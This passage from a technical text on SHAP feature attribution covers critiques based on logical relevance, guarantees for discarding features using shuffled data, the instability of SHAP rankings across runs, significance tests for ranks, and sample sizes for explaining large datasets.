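*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a simpler model in which α sets the size of the effect. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prediction is 1 whenever $x_1=1$, and otherwise it is $1-6\alpha$ for $x_2=0$ and $1+2\alpha$ for $x_2=1$. At (1, 1), $x_1$ gets a SHAP score of 0 and $x_2$ gets $\alpha$, for any $\alpha$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the coalition values are the same as in the table above. With $\alpha=100$, $x_2$ gets 100 because the model predicts −599 and 201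 for rows with $x_1=0$, although it still predicts 1 for rows with $x_1=1$.

### Relevance and sufficiency

The criticism rests on a logical notion of what matters for a prediction. Take a row $v$ and a tolerance $\delta$. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if holding those features at their values in $v$ keeps the prediction within $\delta$ of $f(v)$, for every possible combination of the other features:

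$$x_S=v_S\ \Rightarrow\ |f(x)-f(v)|\le\delta\quad\text{for all }x$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. The critics call such a set an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. At (1, 1), with a tolerance below 0.25, the only minimal sufficient set contains $x_1$ alone, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

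*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) started this line of work with classifiers in which exact SHAP values and relevance disagree. An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero SHAP value, even one larger than a relevant feature's, and a relevant feature can have a SHAP value of zero. In a decision tree from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the one irrelevant feature has the largest absolute SHAP value. Létoffé and colleagues later proved that such cases exist for Boolean classifiers with arbitrarily many features.

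### Continuous and smooth models

The regressor above jumps at $x_1=0.5$, and one might suspect that the jump is to blame. Létoffé and colleagues therefore constructed a model that is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in the prediction never exceeds a fixed multiple of the distance moved. The features are now independent and uniform between 0 and 2, and the row is again (1, 1). With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, their formula simplifies to

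$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+(x_1-1)\,k,\qquad k=\begin{cases}0 & x_1\le1,\ x_2\le1\\ 2 & x_1>1,\ x_2\le1\\ 14(x_2-1) & x_1\le1,\ x_2>1\\ 2(2-x_2) & x_1>1,\ x_2>1\end{cases}$$

The factor $(x_1-1)$ makes the prediction 1 whenever $x_1=1$. The coalition values are again 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1, so the SHAP values are still 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Although the model is continuous, its prediction can change sharply, falling to −14 at (0, 2).

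The model still has kinks, which Létoffé and colleagues remove by replacing the function in a very narrow strip around each one with a polynomial. The polynomial matches the neighbouring pieces in value and in as many derivatives as desired. It also leaves the averages unchanged, so the SHAP values stay the same.

A short polynomial shows the same pattern without any repairs. Suppose $f=x_1^2\,(x_2-\tfrac12)$, where both features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. At (0, 1) the prediction is 0, and with $x_1$ held at 0 it stays 0 for every value of $x_2$. The coalition values are −1/6 for no features, 0 for $x_1$ alone, 1/6 for $x_2$ alone and 0 for both. The SHAP value is again 0 for $x_1$, and it is 1/6 for $x_2$.

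### What SHAP compares

The obvious reply is that SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average over the whole input range among the features, and is not a test of sufficiency. At (1, 1) in the first example, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and knowing that $x_2$ is high raises the expected prediction because it rules out the rows with predictions around −2. Relevance, by contrast, compares the row only with rows that share some of its values.

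The simplest linear model, $f=x_1$, supports this reply. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is zero for any row where $x_1$ equals its mean, even though the model uses no other feature. This is a failure by the critics' standard, but it would mislead few analysts who remember that SHAP values in a linear model measure distance from the mean.

Credit for an irrelevant feature is a more serious problem, and it can occur only when the effect of one feature depends on another. In an additive model with a tolerance of zero, any feature whose function is not constant can change the prediction, so it belongs to every sufficient set. The only irrelevant features are therefore those whose functions are constant, and their SHAP values are zero.

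Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate the reply that attribution and relevance are simply different measures. They argue that a feature with no bearing on a prediction should have no importance. To support this, they prove that, for categorical or discrete features, a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. This nearly restates the definition of relevance, but it has a practical use. Someone who wants a different prediction at (1, 1) has to change $x_1$, but the SHAP values give more importance to $x_2$.

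The criticism therefore refutes a common way of reading SHAP values. Sarpong and Commey describe interventional SHAP as showing how the prediction would change if a feature were set to its baseline value. That description is wrong for $x_2$ at (1, 1), where setting $x_2$ to any other value leaves the prediction unchanged. The description holds only on average over rows in which $x_1$ may also have been replaced. A feature can have a nonzero SHAP value even when changing it would not change this prediction, and it can have a SHAP value of zero even though the model uses it.

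The zero is also fragile, while the credit for $x_2$ is not. In the first example, for all rows where both features are at least 0.5, the SHAP values work out as

$$\phi_1=x_1-\frac{x_2}{4}-0.75,\qquad \phi_2=\frac{x_2}{4}+0.25$$

At (1.2, 1), $x_1$ already gets 0.2. But $x_2$ gets between 0.375 and 0.625 throughout this region, where the prediction equals $x_1$. Over the whole input range, the global importances are about 0.58 for $x_1$ and 1.00 for $x_2$. That ranking is defensible because $x_2$ strongly affects the predictions wherever $x_1$ is low, and nobody who saw these values would discard $x_1$.

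Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, go much further and call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. They count SHAP scores as misleading whenever the scores disagree with relevance, however the reader interprets them. They prove by constructing models that such disagreement is possible in almost any class of model, but they do not show how often it has led a published study to a wrong conclusion.

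### A score based on sufficiency

The critics keep the Shapley formula but set the value of a coalition, $v(S)$, to 1 if $S$ is sufficient and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), the coalitions containing $x_1$ have value 1 and the others have value 0, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Under this definition, irrelevant features always get 0.

For a regressor, this score lacks much of what makes SHAP useful, because it has no units or sign and divides 1 among the features instead of an amount in euros. The ranking of the features also depends on the tolerance the analyst chooses. Suppose $f=1000x_1+x_2$, with both features between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of zero, only the two features together are sufficient, so each gets 0.5 even though one coefficient is a thousand times the other. With a tolerance of 10, fixing $x_1$ is enough, and the scores become 1 and 0.

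The score is also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no score that respects relevance can be tractable in general. Marques-Silva and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their tool, nuSHAP, by testing sufficiency only against a sample of rows. A set then counts as sufficient if no sampled row contradicts it, even if an input outside the sample would.

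Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP package on ten tabular datasets and one set of images of handwritten digits, explaining 50 rows per tabular dataset and 20 images. All the models were classifiers. They scored how closely the two top-five feature rankings agreed, with higher scores for closer agreement and the most weight on the first places. Using absolute SHAP values, average agreement ranged from 0.84 on the iris flower data to 0.00 on the images, with 0.31 on census incomes and 0.08 on an insurance dataset. They conclude that the SHAP package is misleading in almost all the tests.

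In these results, the two scores often differ greatly, particularly with many features. The comparison cannot establish which ranking is more useful to a reader, because it uses nuSHAP's own output as the standard. Marques-Silva and colleagues were also surprised that agreement never reached 1. With their settings, the basic form of the agreement measure, which compares only the first five places, gives identical lists a value of only 0.97, which is the highest they recorded.

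### Discarding features with low global importance

Analysts often use global importance to decide which features deserve attention. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, list examples, including a wastewater study that picked the top 4 of 32 features for a closer look. They ask whether a global importance near zero means that the predictions hardly depend on the feature. An average can hide large effects on a few rows. More fundamentally, they found that a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly zero on every row that can occur, even though the predictions on those rows depend on it.

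Suppose only three kinds of flat exist, all equally common: one room without a garden, two rooms without a garden, and three rooms with a garden. The table gives a model's predictions in thousands of euros. Combinations marked with an asterisk never occur, but interventional SHAP uses them.

| | No garden | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 room | 120 | 480* |
| 2 rooms | 180 | 180* |
| 3 rooms | 180* | 300 |

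The average prediction over the real flats is 200. With these flats as background rows, the number of rooms makes the following contributions:

| Flat | Rooms learnt first | Rooms learnt second | SHAP value of rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 room, no garden | 240 − 200 = 40 | 120 − 160 = −40 | 0 |
| 2 rooms, no garden | 180 − 200 = −20 | 180 − 160 = 20 | 0 |
| 3 rooms, garden | 220 − 200 = 20 | 300 − 320 = −20 | 0 |

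The number of rooms has a global importance of zero, and the garden has a global importance of about 67. An analyst who drops the number of rooms can no longer tell the first two flats apart, although the model's predictions for them differ by 60,000 euros. The cancellation is the same as in the two-feature regressor, but here it happens on every real row.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their own examples with a linear program, which works because SHAP values are linear in the model's predictions. The program searches for predictions that make a feature's SHAP values zero on all real rows while keeping the predictions for two of those rows as far apart as possible. In their main example the data lie on a ring, and in others they lie on grids of nine and sixteen cells. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such exact cancellation, but a dishonest developer might produce it deliberately.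 In 2020, researchers had already exploited SHAP's dependence on unreal rows to make an unfair model look fair.

The proposed remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing SHAP, and to use the shuffled rows as both the background rows and the explained rows. Shuffling breaks the links between features, so any combination of values can occur, including those in which the model's dependence was hidden. In the example with the flats, the global importance of rooms rises from zero to about 27,000 euros.

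Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove two guarantees about exact SHAP values:

- If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on the feature for any of those combinations. The converse also holds.
- Suppose the model has $p$ features and its predictions lie between 0 and 1. If a feature's global importance on shuffled data is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function $g$ that does not use the feature comes close to the model, with a mean squared difference below $p^2\varepsilon$.

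The second guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra error term for the finite sample of rows, even if Kernel SHAP approximates the exact SHAP values poorly.

The bound is loose in practice. With 8 features and an importance of 0.001, it allows a typical difference of about a quarter of the model's output range. A constant prediction of 0.5 always has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25 from the model, so the bound adds information only when $p^2\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. For 30 features, $\varepsilon$ has to be under 0.00028, or about 280 euros when predictions range over a million euros.

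The bound is also an average over shuffled rows. If real rows are only a small part of them, the difference on real rows could be much larger. The bound concerns a stand-in for the existing model, so it does not show how accurate a model retrained without the feature would be.

Importances computed on shuffled data are suitable for deciding whether to discard a feature, but they describe poorly how the model treats real cases, because many of the shuffled rows are impossible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods for eliminating features exist, and they offer the shuffle as a simple safeguard for people who already use SHAP for this purpose.

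### How much one explanation reveals

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what a person learns about a model from a single explanation, beyond the prediction itself. The person starts out knowing only the model's class, for example decision trees with at most three levels. The prediction for a row rules out every model in the class that gives a different value for that row, and the SHAP values rule out any remaining models that would have produced different SHAP values.

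Ruling out a few models is not enough to count. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less flexible than before. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is the ability to fit random noise. One draws $n$ random rows, labels each +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin, and finds the model in the group that matches the labels best:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

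Here $\sigma_i$ is the label of row $x_i$. If the group can fit the noise as well after the explanation as before, the explanation has not narrowed down what the model might predict for other rows.

For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP fails this test. The SHAP values of a flat with 100 m² at 2 km from the centre depend on the average prediction and on the predictions for rows that share at least one value with it, such as 100 m² at 7 km. A flat with 101 m² at 2.1 km shares neither value, so a deep enough tree can put it in a tiny leaf of its own and predict anything there, while barely changing the average and leaving the predictions for the matching rows unchanged. The tree can do the same for any number of other flats. The proof relies on continuous features, where two random rows almost never share an exact value, so it does not cover a table with yes-or-no columns.

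SHAP fails even for additive models if each feature's function can be a tree of unlimited depth. Interventional SHAP recovers each function exactly, up to a constant, but only at the explained row. If that row has an area of 100 m², the contribution for 101 m² could still be anything.

SHAP explanations lower the complexity of the set of trees with a fixed maximum depth. Subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from a prediction gives the average prediction. A tree with at most $K$ levels of splits has at most $2^K$ leaves. If fitting the random labels uses all of them, the tree cannot also adjust its average prediction, and for some labels that average will not match the one given by the explanation. The explanation therefore rules out some of the trees that would have fitted the random labels best.

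Passing is a modest achievement, though, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. The proof uses only the average prediction, so a developer who disclosed only that number would also pass. The proof also needs at least $2^K$ rows. That is 64 rows for a tree with six levels, but 500 boosted trees of six levels each, written out as a single tree, can be 3,000 levels deep, which would require at least $2^{3000}$ rows.

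Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single predictions are meaningless for auditing unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's local stability. They doubt that such explanations could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, on the right to an explanation. Their conclusion applies most directly to a loan applicant who receives one list of SHAP values and cannot query the model. An analyst who has the model can check its predictions on neighbouring rows.

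## Rankings that change from run to run

Explaining the same model on the same rows twice can produce two different rankings, because many estimators randomly sample background rows, coalitions or both. In the earlier example with two background flats, distance ranks first if only one of the flats is used as the background, and area ranks first if only the other is used.

Larger backgrounds reduce this error at a known rate. Since SHAP values are averages over the background rows, their standard error with $m$ randomly drawn rows is

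$$\text{SE}(\phi_i)=\frac{s_i}{\sqrt m}$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s SHAP value from one background row to the next. Ten times as many rows cut the variance to a tenth, but the standard error only to about a third. Two features can easily swap places when the gap between them is no larger than this error.

### Mortality predictions in intensive care

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, using 44,918 intensive-care admissions, 3,958 of which ended in the patient's death. They trained a three-layer neural network on 70% of the admissions and explained its predictions for the other 13,476. They kept the network and the explained rows fixed and drew 100 background samples from the training data at each of six sizes, from 100 to 1,000 rows.

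The network is a classifier, but SHAP divides its output, a probability of death, among the features just as it divides a predicted price. The runs used DeepExplainer, a part of the SHAP package that works backwards through a network's layers and does not sample coalitions, so only the background rows changed between runs.

The variance of the absolute SHAP values, summed over the 21 features, fell by a factor of about 13 between 100 and 1,000 background rows, slightly more than the formula predicts. Yuan and colleagues then ranked the features by global importance in every run and compared all 4,950 pairs of rankings at each background size. They used two measures that divide each ranking into quarters.

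The measure of exact order adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation that compares word sequences. It lists the neighbouring pairs of features in each quarter of one ranking and finds the share $p_q$ of them that also appear, in the same order, in that quarter of the other ranking. It then averages the fourth roots of these shares:

$$\text{exact-order agreement}=\frac14\sum_{q=1}^{4}p_q^{1/4}$$

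For each quarter, the measure of quartile membership divides the number of features that both rankings place there by the number that at least one of them places there. It then averages the results, ignoring the order of features within each quarter.

Suppose one run ranks twelve features from a to l, and another run swaps b with c and g with h. In the first quarter of the ranking, the adjacent pairs ab and bc become ac and cb, so none match. None match in the third quarter either, but all match in the second and fourth. Exact-order agreement is therefore 0.5. Yuan and colleagues print 0.25 for this example, which is an arithmetic slip. Quartile membership is 1 because every feature stays in its quarter.

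| Quarter of the ranking | Exact order, 100 rows | Exact order, 1,000 rows | Membership, 100 rows | Membership, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.478 | 0.657 | 0.903 | 0.936 |
| Second | 0.269 | 0.476 | 0.787 | 0.855 |
| Third | 0.360 | 0.624 | 0.832 | 0.911 |
| Least important | 0.619 | 0.818 | 0.950 | 0.993 |
| Average | 0.432 | 0.644 | 0.868 | 0.924 |

The fourth root makes the exact-order scores look better than the underlying agreement. With 21 features, each quarter contains five or six, and a single matching pair gives a score of at least 0.67. An average of 0.432 therefore means that at least a third of the comparisons between quarters had no matching pair. Quarter membership was much more stable, so a background of 100 rows was usually enough to tell roughly where a feature belongs.

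The middle of the ranking was the least stable part. When stability is measured by whether a feature stays in the same quarter of the ranking, this is partly an effect of the measure, because a feature can move up or down out of a middle quarter but can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one direction.

Explaining 13,476 rows did not average out the background error, because they all shared one background. How much this error affects a ranking depends on the model and on how the features are distributed. In a linear model, an error in a feature's background mean shifts all of that feature's SHAP values equally, so some absolute values grow while others shrink. With 100 background rows, the mean is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation. This changes global importance by about 0.5% for a normally distributed feature and by 3% to 4% for a strongly skewed feature with an exponential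 distribution. The larger change is enough to reorder features with similar importance.

Yuan and colleagues recommend a trial run with 100 background rows to estimate the compute needed, then using as many rows as the available compute allows. They tested only one dataset and one network, and they do not derive an optimal number of rows.

### Different reasons for the same prediction

Rankings for single predictions can be less stable because the attributions are not averaged over explained rows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term "explanation multiplicity" when the same procedure gives different explanations for the same case. They separate two causes, model training and the drawing of background rows, by varying a different random seed for each.

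The experiments tested explanations of the predicted probabilities from five types of classifier on four datasets, with 100 background rows and five runs per setting. This gives ten pairs of runs to compare for each case. The table shows how often two runs disagreed when the model stayed fixed. It covers Kernel SHAP on the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. This combination had the highest disagreement over the top three features when the background rows were drawn at random.

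| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs of runs with different leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, which records whether borrowers fell seriously behind on payments, the top feature was not the same in all five runs for 68% of applicants. Yet the SHAP values themselves differed little. The distance between two runs' SHAP values almost never exceeded the benchmark set by Hwang and colleagues, the typical distance between two random divisions of a total of 0.4 among the features. That benchmark is lenient for this dataset, where only 6.7% of borrowers defaulted and many predicted probabilities are probably close to zero. When all the contributions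 are small, tiny errors can reorder them, so an explanation can be unstable even when the model's prediction is confident.

Using more background rows reduced disagreement, though slowly. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, disagreement disappeared when all 313 training rows were used as background. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks with all 790 training rows. The background was then the same in every run, so the likely cause is coalition sampling. Kernel SHAP used at most 1,024 coalitions, which is enough to cover every coalition for ten features but only a small fraction of the 65,536 for sixteen.

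Replacing the background with cluster averages, as recommended in a warning from the SHAP package, also makes results more stable. Repeated runs agreed closely, but their results often differed from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of explanations based on 100 cluster averages, compared with only 6% of those based on 100 random rows. Cluster averages leave out the variation within each cluster, and a nonlinear model's prediction for an average row generally differs from its average prediction across rows.

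Hwang and colleagues also tried compress-then-explain, a method that selects real rows that together resemble the full dataset. It reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit, but slightly increased it on German Credit and Diabetes.

In wide tables, two runs can differ in which features they keep as well as in how they order them. On heart-rhythm data with 278 features, where each explanation kept only ten, the top-three sets differed in about 80% of pairs of runs.

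On the two small datasets, retraining the model with a new seed usually caused more disagreement between rankings than redrawing the background rows, but on the two large datasets it usually caused less. Disagreement after retraining isn't necessarily an error in SHAP, because the retrained model may use its inputs differently. Using more background rows would not remove that disagreement.

Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting several runs together. They give the example of a German Credit applicant whom the model considers a bad risk with a probability of 0.94:

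| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

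For this applicant, no feature reached the top three in at least four of the five runs. A lender that ran the calculation once could have told the applicant to worry about existing credits, which had almost no effect in the median run. This applicant is an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that reached the top three in at least four runs. Repeating the calculation is also slow. One run over 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

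### Coalition sampling and stable wrong answers

In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) trace the instability of Kernel SHAP to the way it selects coalitions. They group coalitions into layers. The first layer contains the coalitions with one feature known or one absent, the second those with two known or two absent, and so on. Kernel SHAP includes every coalition in the first layers, then samples at random from all the others.

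With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, Kernel SHAP includes all 30 coalitions in the first layer and all 210 in the second. It then draws the remaining 960 at random from 32,526 candidates, even though all 910 coalitions in the third layer would fit within the budget. ST-SHAP, an alternative from Kelodjou and colleagues, includes the whole third layer and draws only the last 50 coalitions at random, from the fourth. When the budget exactly covers a set of complete layers, ST-SHAP draws nothing at random. On the Boston housing data, a regression dataset with 13 features, this happens at 26, 182 and 754 coalitions. At each of those budgets, all 20 repeated runs selected the same four features.

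Identical results can still be inaccurate. If ST-SHAP uses only the first layer, it sees what each feature adds to the empty coalition and what it adds to the coalition of all other features. Kelodjou and colleagues show that the resulting scores are

$$\phi_j=\tilde\phi_j+\frac1p\Big(v(N)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i=1}^{p}\tilde\phi_i\Big)$$

$$\tilde\phi_j=\tfrac12\big[v(\{j\})-v(\varnothing)+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})\big]$$

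The last term of the first equation spreads any shortfall or excess evenly over all features so that the scores sum to the right total. These scores equal the exact SHAP values if features interact at most in pairs, but they can be wrong when three or more interact. Suppose a model has ten features, and three of them together raise a prediction by 30 thousand euros but have no effect unless all three are known. The exact SHAP values, in thousands of euros, are 10 for each of the three and zero for the other seven, which the model ignores. The first-layer scores are 13.5 for each of the three and −1.5 for each of the other seven, and these errors are the same in every run.

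In tests on real data, the first-layer ranking was often close to the exact one. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.91 for a random forest on the Boston data but only 0.64 for one on credit-card defaults.

### Testing whether a rank is settled

Two runs may agree by luck, so a few repetitions do not show that a ranking is right. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, propose a test that finds how many of the top ranks an analyst can rely on, with the probability of error limited to a chosen $\alpha$.

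The analyst first estimates the variance of each feature's score. Shapley sampling, a simple estimator, draws random orderings of the features and averages each feature's contributions across them. The variance of that average is the variance of the individual contributions divided by the number of orderings. For Kernel SHAP, Goldwasser and Hooker resample the coalitions with replacement 250 times, refit the regression each time and measure how much the results vary.

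The next step is to sort the features by score and test the first against every lower one. The test has to allow for the fact that the analyst picked the winner after seeing the scores, since a feature can come first partly by luck. Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, proves that for independent scores the test amounts to a simple rule. The first rank passes if

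$$\min_{j>1}\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}}>z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where $\hat\phi_j$ is the score in place $j$ and $\sigma_j$ its standard error. For an error limit of 5%, the threshold is 1.96, compared with 1.64 for a one-sided test of two features chosen in advance.

If the first feature passes, the analyst tests the second against all those below it, and continues until a test fails. The number of passes is the number of verified ranks. Suppose a flat's absolute SHAP values, in thousands of euros, come out as follows:

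| Rank | Feature | Score | Standard error | Smallest standardised gap to a lower feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Area | 60 | 4 | 2.79 (condition) |
| 2 | Distance | 45 | 3 | 1.72 (condition) |
| 3 | Building age | 30 | 3 | 0.60 (condition) |
| 4 | Condition | 22 | 13 | |

With a limit of 5%, only the first rank passes. Distance is clearly ahead of building age, with a standardised gap of 3.54, but the score for condition is so imprecise that its true rank might be second. With a limit of 10%, the threshold is 1.64 and the first two ranks pass.

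A test against the runner-up alone would have missed this. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025), which introduced the underlying test for unequal variances, gives an example with five scores. The score with the highest true value is very imprecise and by chance ranks below third place. Comparing only the top two gives a p-value of two in a billion in favour of the wrong winner, while the full test gives 0.42. With a nominal error limit of 5%, the two-score comparison would be wrong at least 34% of the time in this setting.

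Stopping at the first failure keeps the error rate at or below $\alpha$ without any correction for multiple tests. If the first two ranks are wrong, any longer list that starts with them is wrong too. The procedure can therefore report a wrong list only if it accepts the first false claim it tests, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. An analyst who only needs to know the top $K$ features, in any order, can instead test each of them against every feature outside the group.

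Goldwasser and Hooker tried this on neural-network classifiers for five datasets, explaining 30 cases from each 50 times. They took the most frequent ranking as the truth, and the error rate stayed within the limit for every case. But the test often verified very little. On German Credit, with a limit of 5%, it could not confirm even the leading feature for more than a quarter of the cases.

The guarantee assumes that the scores are independent, normally distributed and unbiased, with known variances. Kernel SHAP scores are not independent because the method estimates them all from the same coalitions, although the observed error rates stayed within the limit. For the top-$K$ set, Sood extends the test to correlated scores. The simple rule remains safe if the denominator is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, which accounts for their correlation.

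This extension also helps with background error. If an analyst reuses the same 100 background rows, the original test can verify a ranking only for those 100 rows. For a single prediction, the analyst could keep the SHAP values against each background row separately, calculate how the average varies and covaries across features, and apply Sood's rule. A passing result would then also cover the choice of background rows.

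### Sampling until the top features are settled

When a ranking fails the test, an analyst can draw more samples and test again. Repeating an ordinary test this way raises the error rate, because each repeat is another chance for a ranking to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that keep sampling until the top $K$ features pass or the budget runs out.

SPRT-SHAP uses Kernel SHAP and adds coalitions in batches of 1,000, up to 50,000. After each batch, it computes a likelihood ratio that compares how well the data fit the observed order and the best alternative in which that order is wrong. The ratio must exceed a threshold for every comparison, and the threshold accounts for testing at any time. In the experiments, the threshold was 8 for an error limit of 10%.

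StableSHAP uses Shapley sampling, which estimates each feature separately, and starts with 100 samples per feature. When it cannot separate two features $i$ and $j$, it discards the samples for both and draws new ones. If both get the same number of samples, the number they are likely to need is

$$n'=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(s_i^2+s_j^2)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are now the standard deviations of the individual sampled contributions. If these are both 30 thousand euros, separating two features whose scores differ by 2 thousand takes about 1,220 samples each at a limit of 10%. A difference of 1 thousand takes four times as many. In the experiments, Goldwasser and Hooker used a variant that gives more samples to the more variable feature and capped the number at 10,000 per feature.

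Discarding the old samples makes each new test independent of the previous ones. But each retest is another chance to confirm a wrong order, so the evidence that StableSHAP stays within its error limit over a whole run comes more from the experiments than from this independence.

The Adult census data has 32,561 rows and 12 features, and the model predicts whether a person has a high income. The table shows the highest error rate among the 30 people for each setting:

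| Goal | Error limit | StableSHAP | SPRT-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two, in order | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Top two, in order | 20% | 16% | 2% |
| Top five, in order | 10% | 6% | did not settle |
| Top five, in order | 20% | 14% | did not settle |
| Top five, any order | 10% | 6% | 0% |
| Top five, any order | 20% | 14% | 8% |

SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors, but it ranked the top five too rarely to be scored. StableSHAP is efficient because it concentrates samples on features whose order is in doubt. For one person in the Adult data, marital status was so far ahead that the first 100 samples were enough. Occupation ranked well below the top five but needed many more samples, because its estimates varied so much that it might have belonged higher. Ordinary Shapley sampling, with the same total number of samples spread evenly over the features, made more ranking errors in every setting and often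 exceeded the limit.

These error rates include only people for whom an algorithm settled the ranking in at least 90% of its runs, so they leave out the cases where SHAP values are closest. When two features have nearly equal SHAP values, it may be impractical to draw enough samples to settle their order, and a report can list them as tied.

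## Computing importance on a sample of a large dataset

Global importance is an average over the explained rows, so a ranking also depends on which rows the analyst explains and how many. With a million rows and a slow estimator, explaining every row may take too long. The analyst can instead explain a sample, and can choose its size with a method from survey research.

### Slovin's formula

Slovin's formula gives a sample size $n$ for a dataset of $N$ rows and a chosen margin of error $e$:

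$$n=\frac{N}{1+Ne^2}$$

It comes from estimating a share, such as the share of voters who favour a proposal. If the true share is $p$, the share found among $n$ random voters has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is largest when $p$ is one half, where it equals $1/(2\sqrt n)$. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the truth, so the margin of error is at most $1/\sqrt n$. Drawing without replacement from a finite population shrinks the error by a factor of $\sqrt{1-n/N}$. Setting the reduced margin equal to $e$ gives

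$$e^2=\frac1n-\frac1N$$

and solving for $n$ gives Slovin's formula.

| Rows in the dataset | Sample at $e=0.05$ | Share of the dataset | Sample at $e=0.01$ | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 286 | 29% | 909 | 91% |
| 7,600 | 380 | 5% | 4,318 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 398 | 0.4% | 9,091 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 0.04% | 9,901 | 1% |

The sample size levels off at $1/e^2$, which is 400 for a margin of 0.05. Survey companies get nearly the same numbers using 1.96 standard errors instead of two. Medallia's *Sample size methodology* lists 370 respondents for a population of 10,000, 384 for a million and 385 for 350 million.

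A margin of 0.05 has a clear meaning for a share, which lies between 0 and 1, but not for global importance, which may be in euros and has no upper limit. The formula also does not account for how much the SHAP values vary from row to row.

### Bachmann's test

In *Efficient XAI*, Bachmann (2025) tested Slovin's formula as a low-compute way to reduce the data for SHAP. Bachmann examined how stable the SHAP values were under subsampling, using synthetic datasets that varied in size and in the types and distributions of their features and targets.

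SHAP values stayed stable for features in the middle of the ranking and fluctuated more for those at the top or bottom. Results were more robust for categorical features and features without a skewed distribution, and more variable when the target was highly skewed. Bachmann also found that the formula became less effective when the sample was smaller than 5% of the dataset.

That warning applies to most cases in which an analyst would want to sample. The sample falls below 5% of the dataset once $N$ exceeds $19/e^2$, which is 7,600 rows at a margin of 0.05. At the same margin, the formula gives a sample for a million rows that is 125 times smaller than 5% of the dataset.

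It is hard to see why the percentage should matter if the model stays fixed. For a random sample drawn without replacement, the standard error of feature $j$'s global importance is

$$\text{SE}(I_j)=s_j\sqrt{\frac1n-\frac1N}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the feature's absolute SHAP values across rows. Under Slovin's formula, the square root equals $e$, so the standard error is $e\,s_j$ for a dataset of any size. If the absolute SHAP values for floor area have a standard deviation of 45,000 euros, a margin of 0.05 gives a standard error of 2,250 euros for 10,000 flats and for a million.

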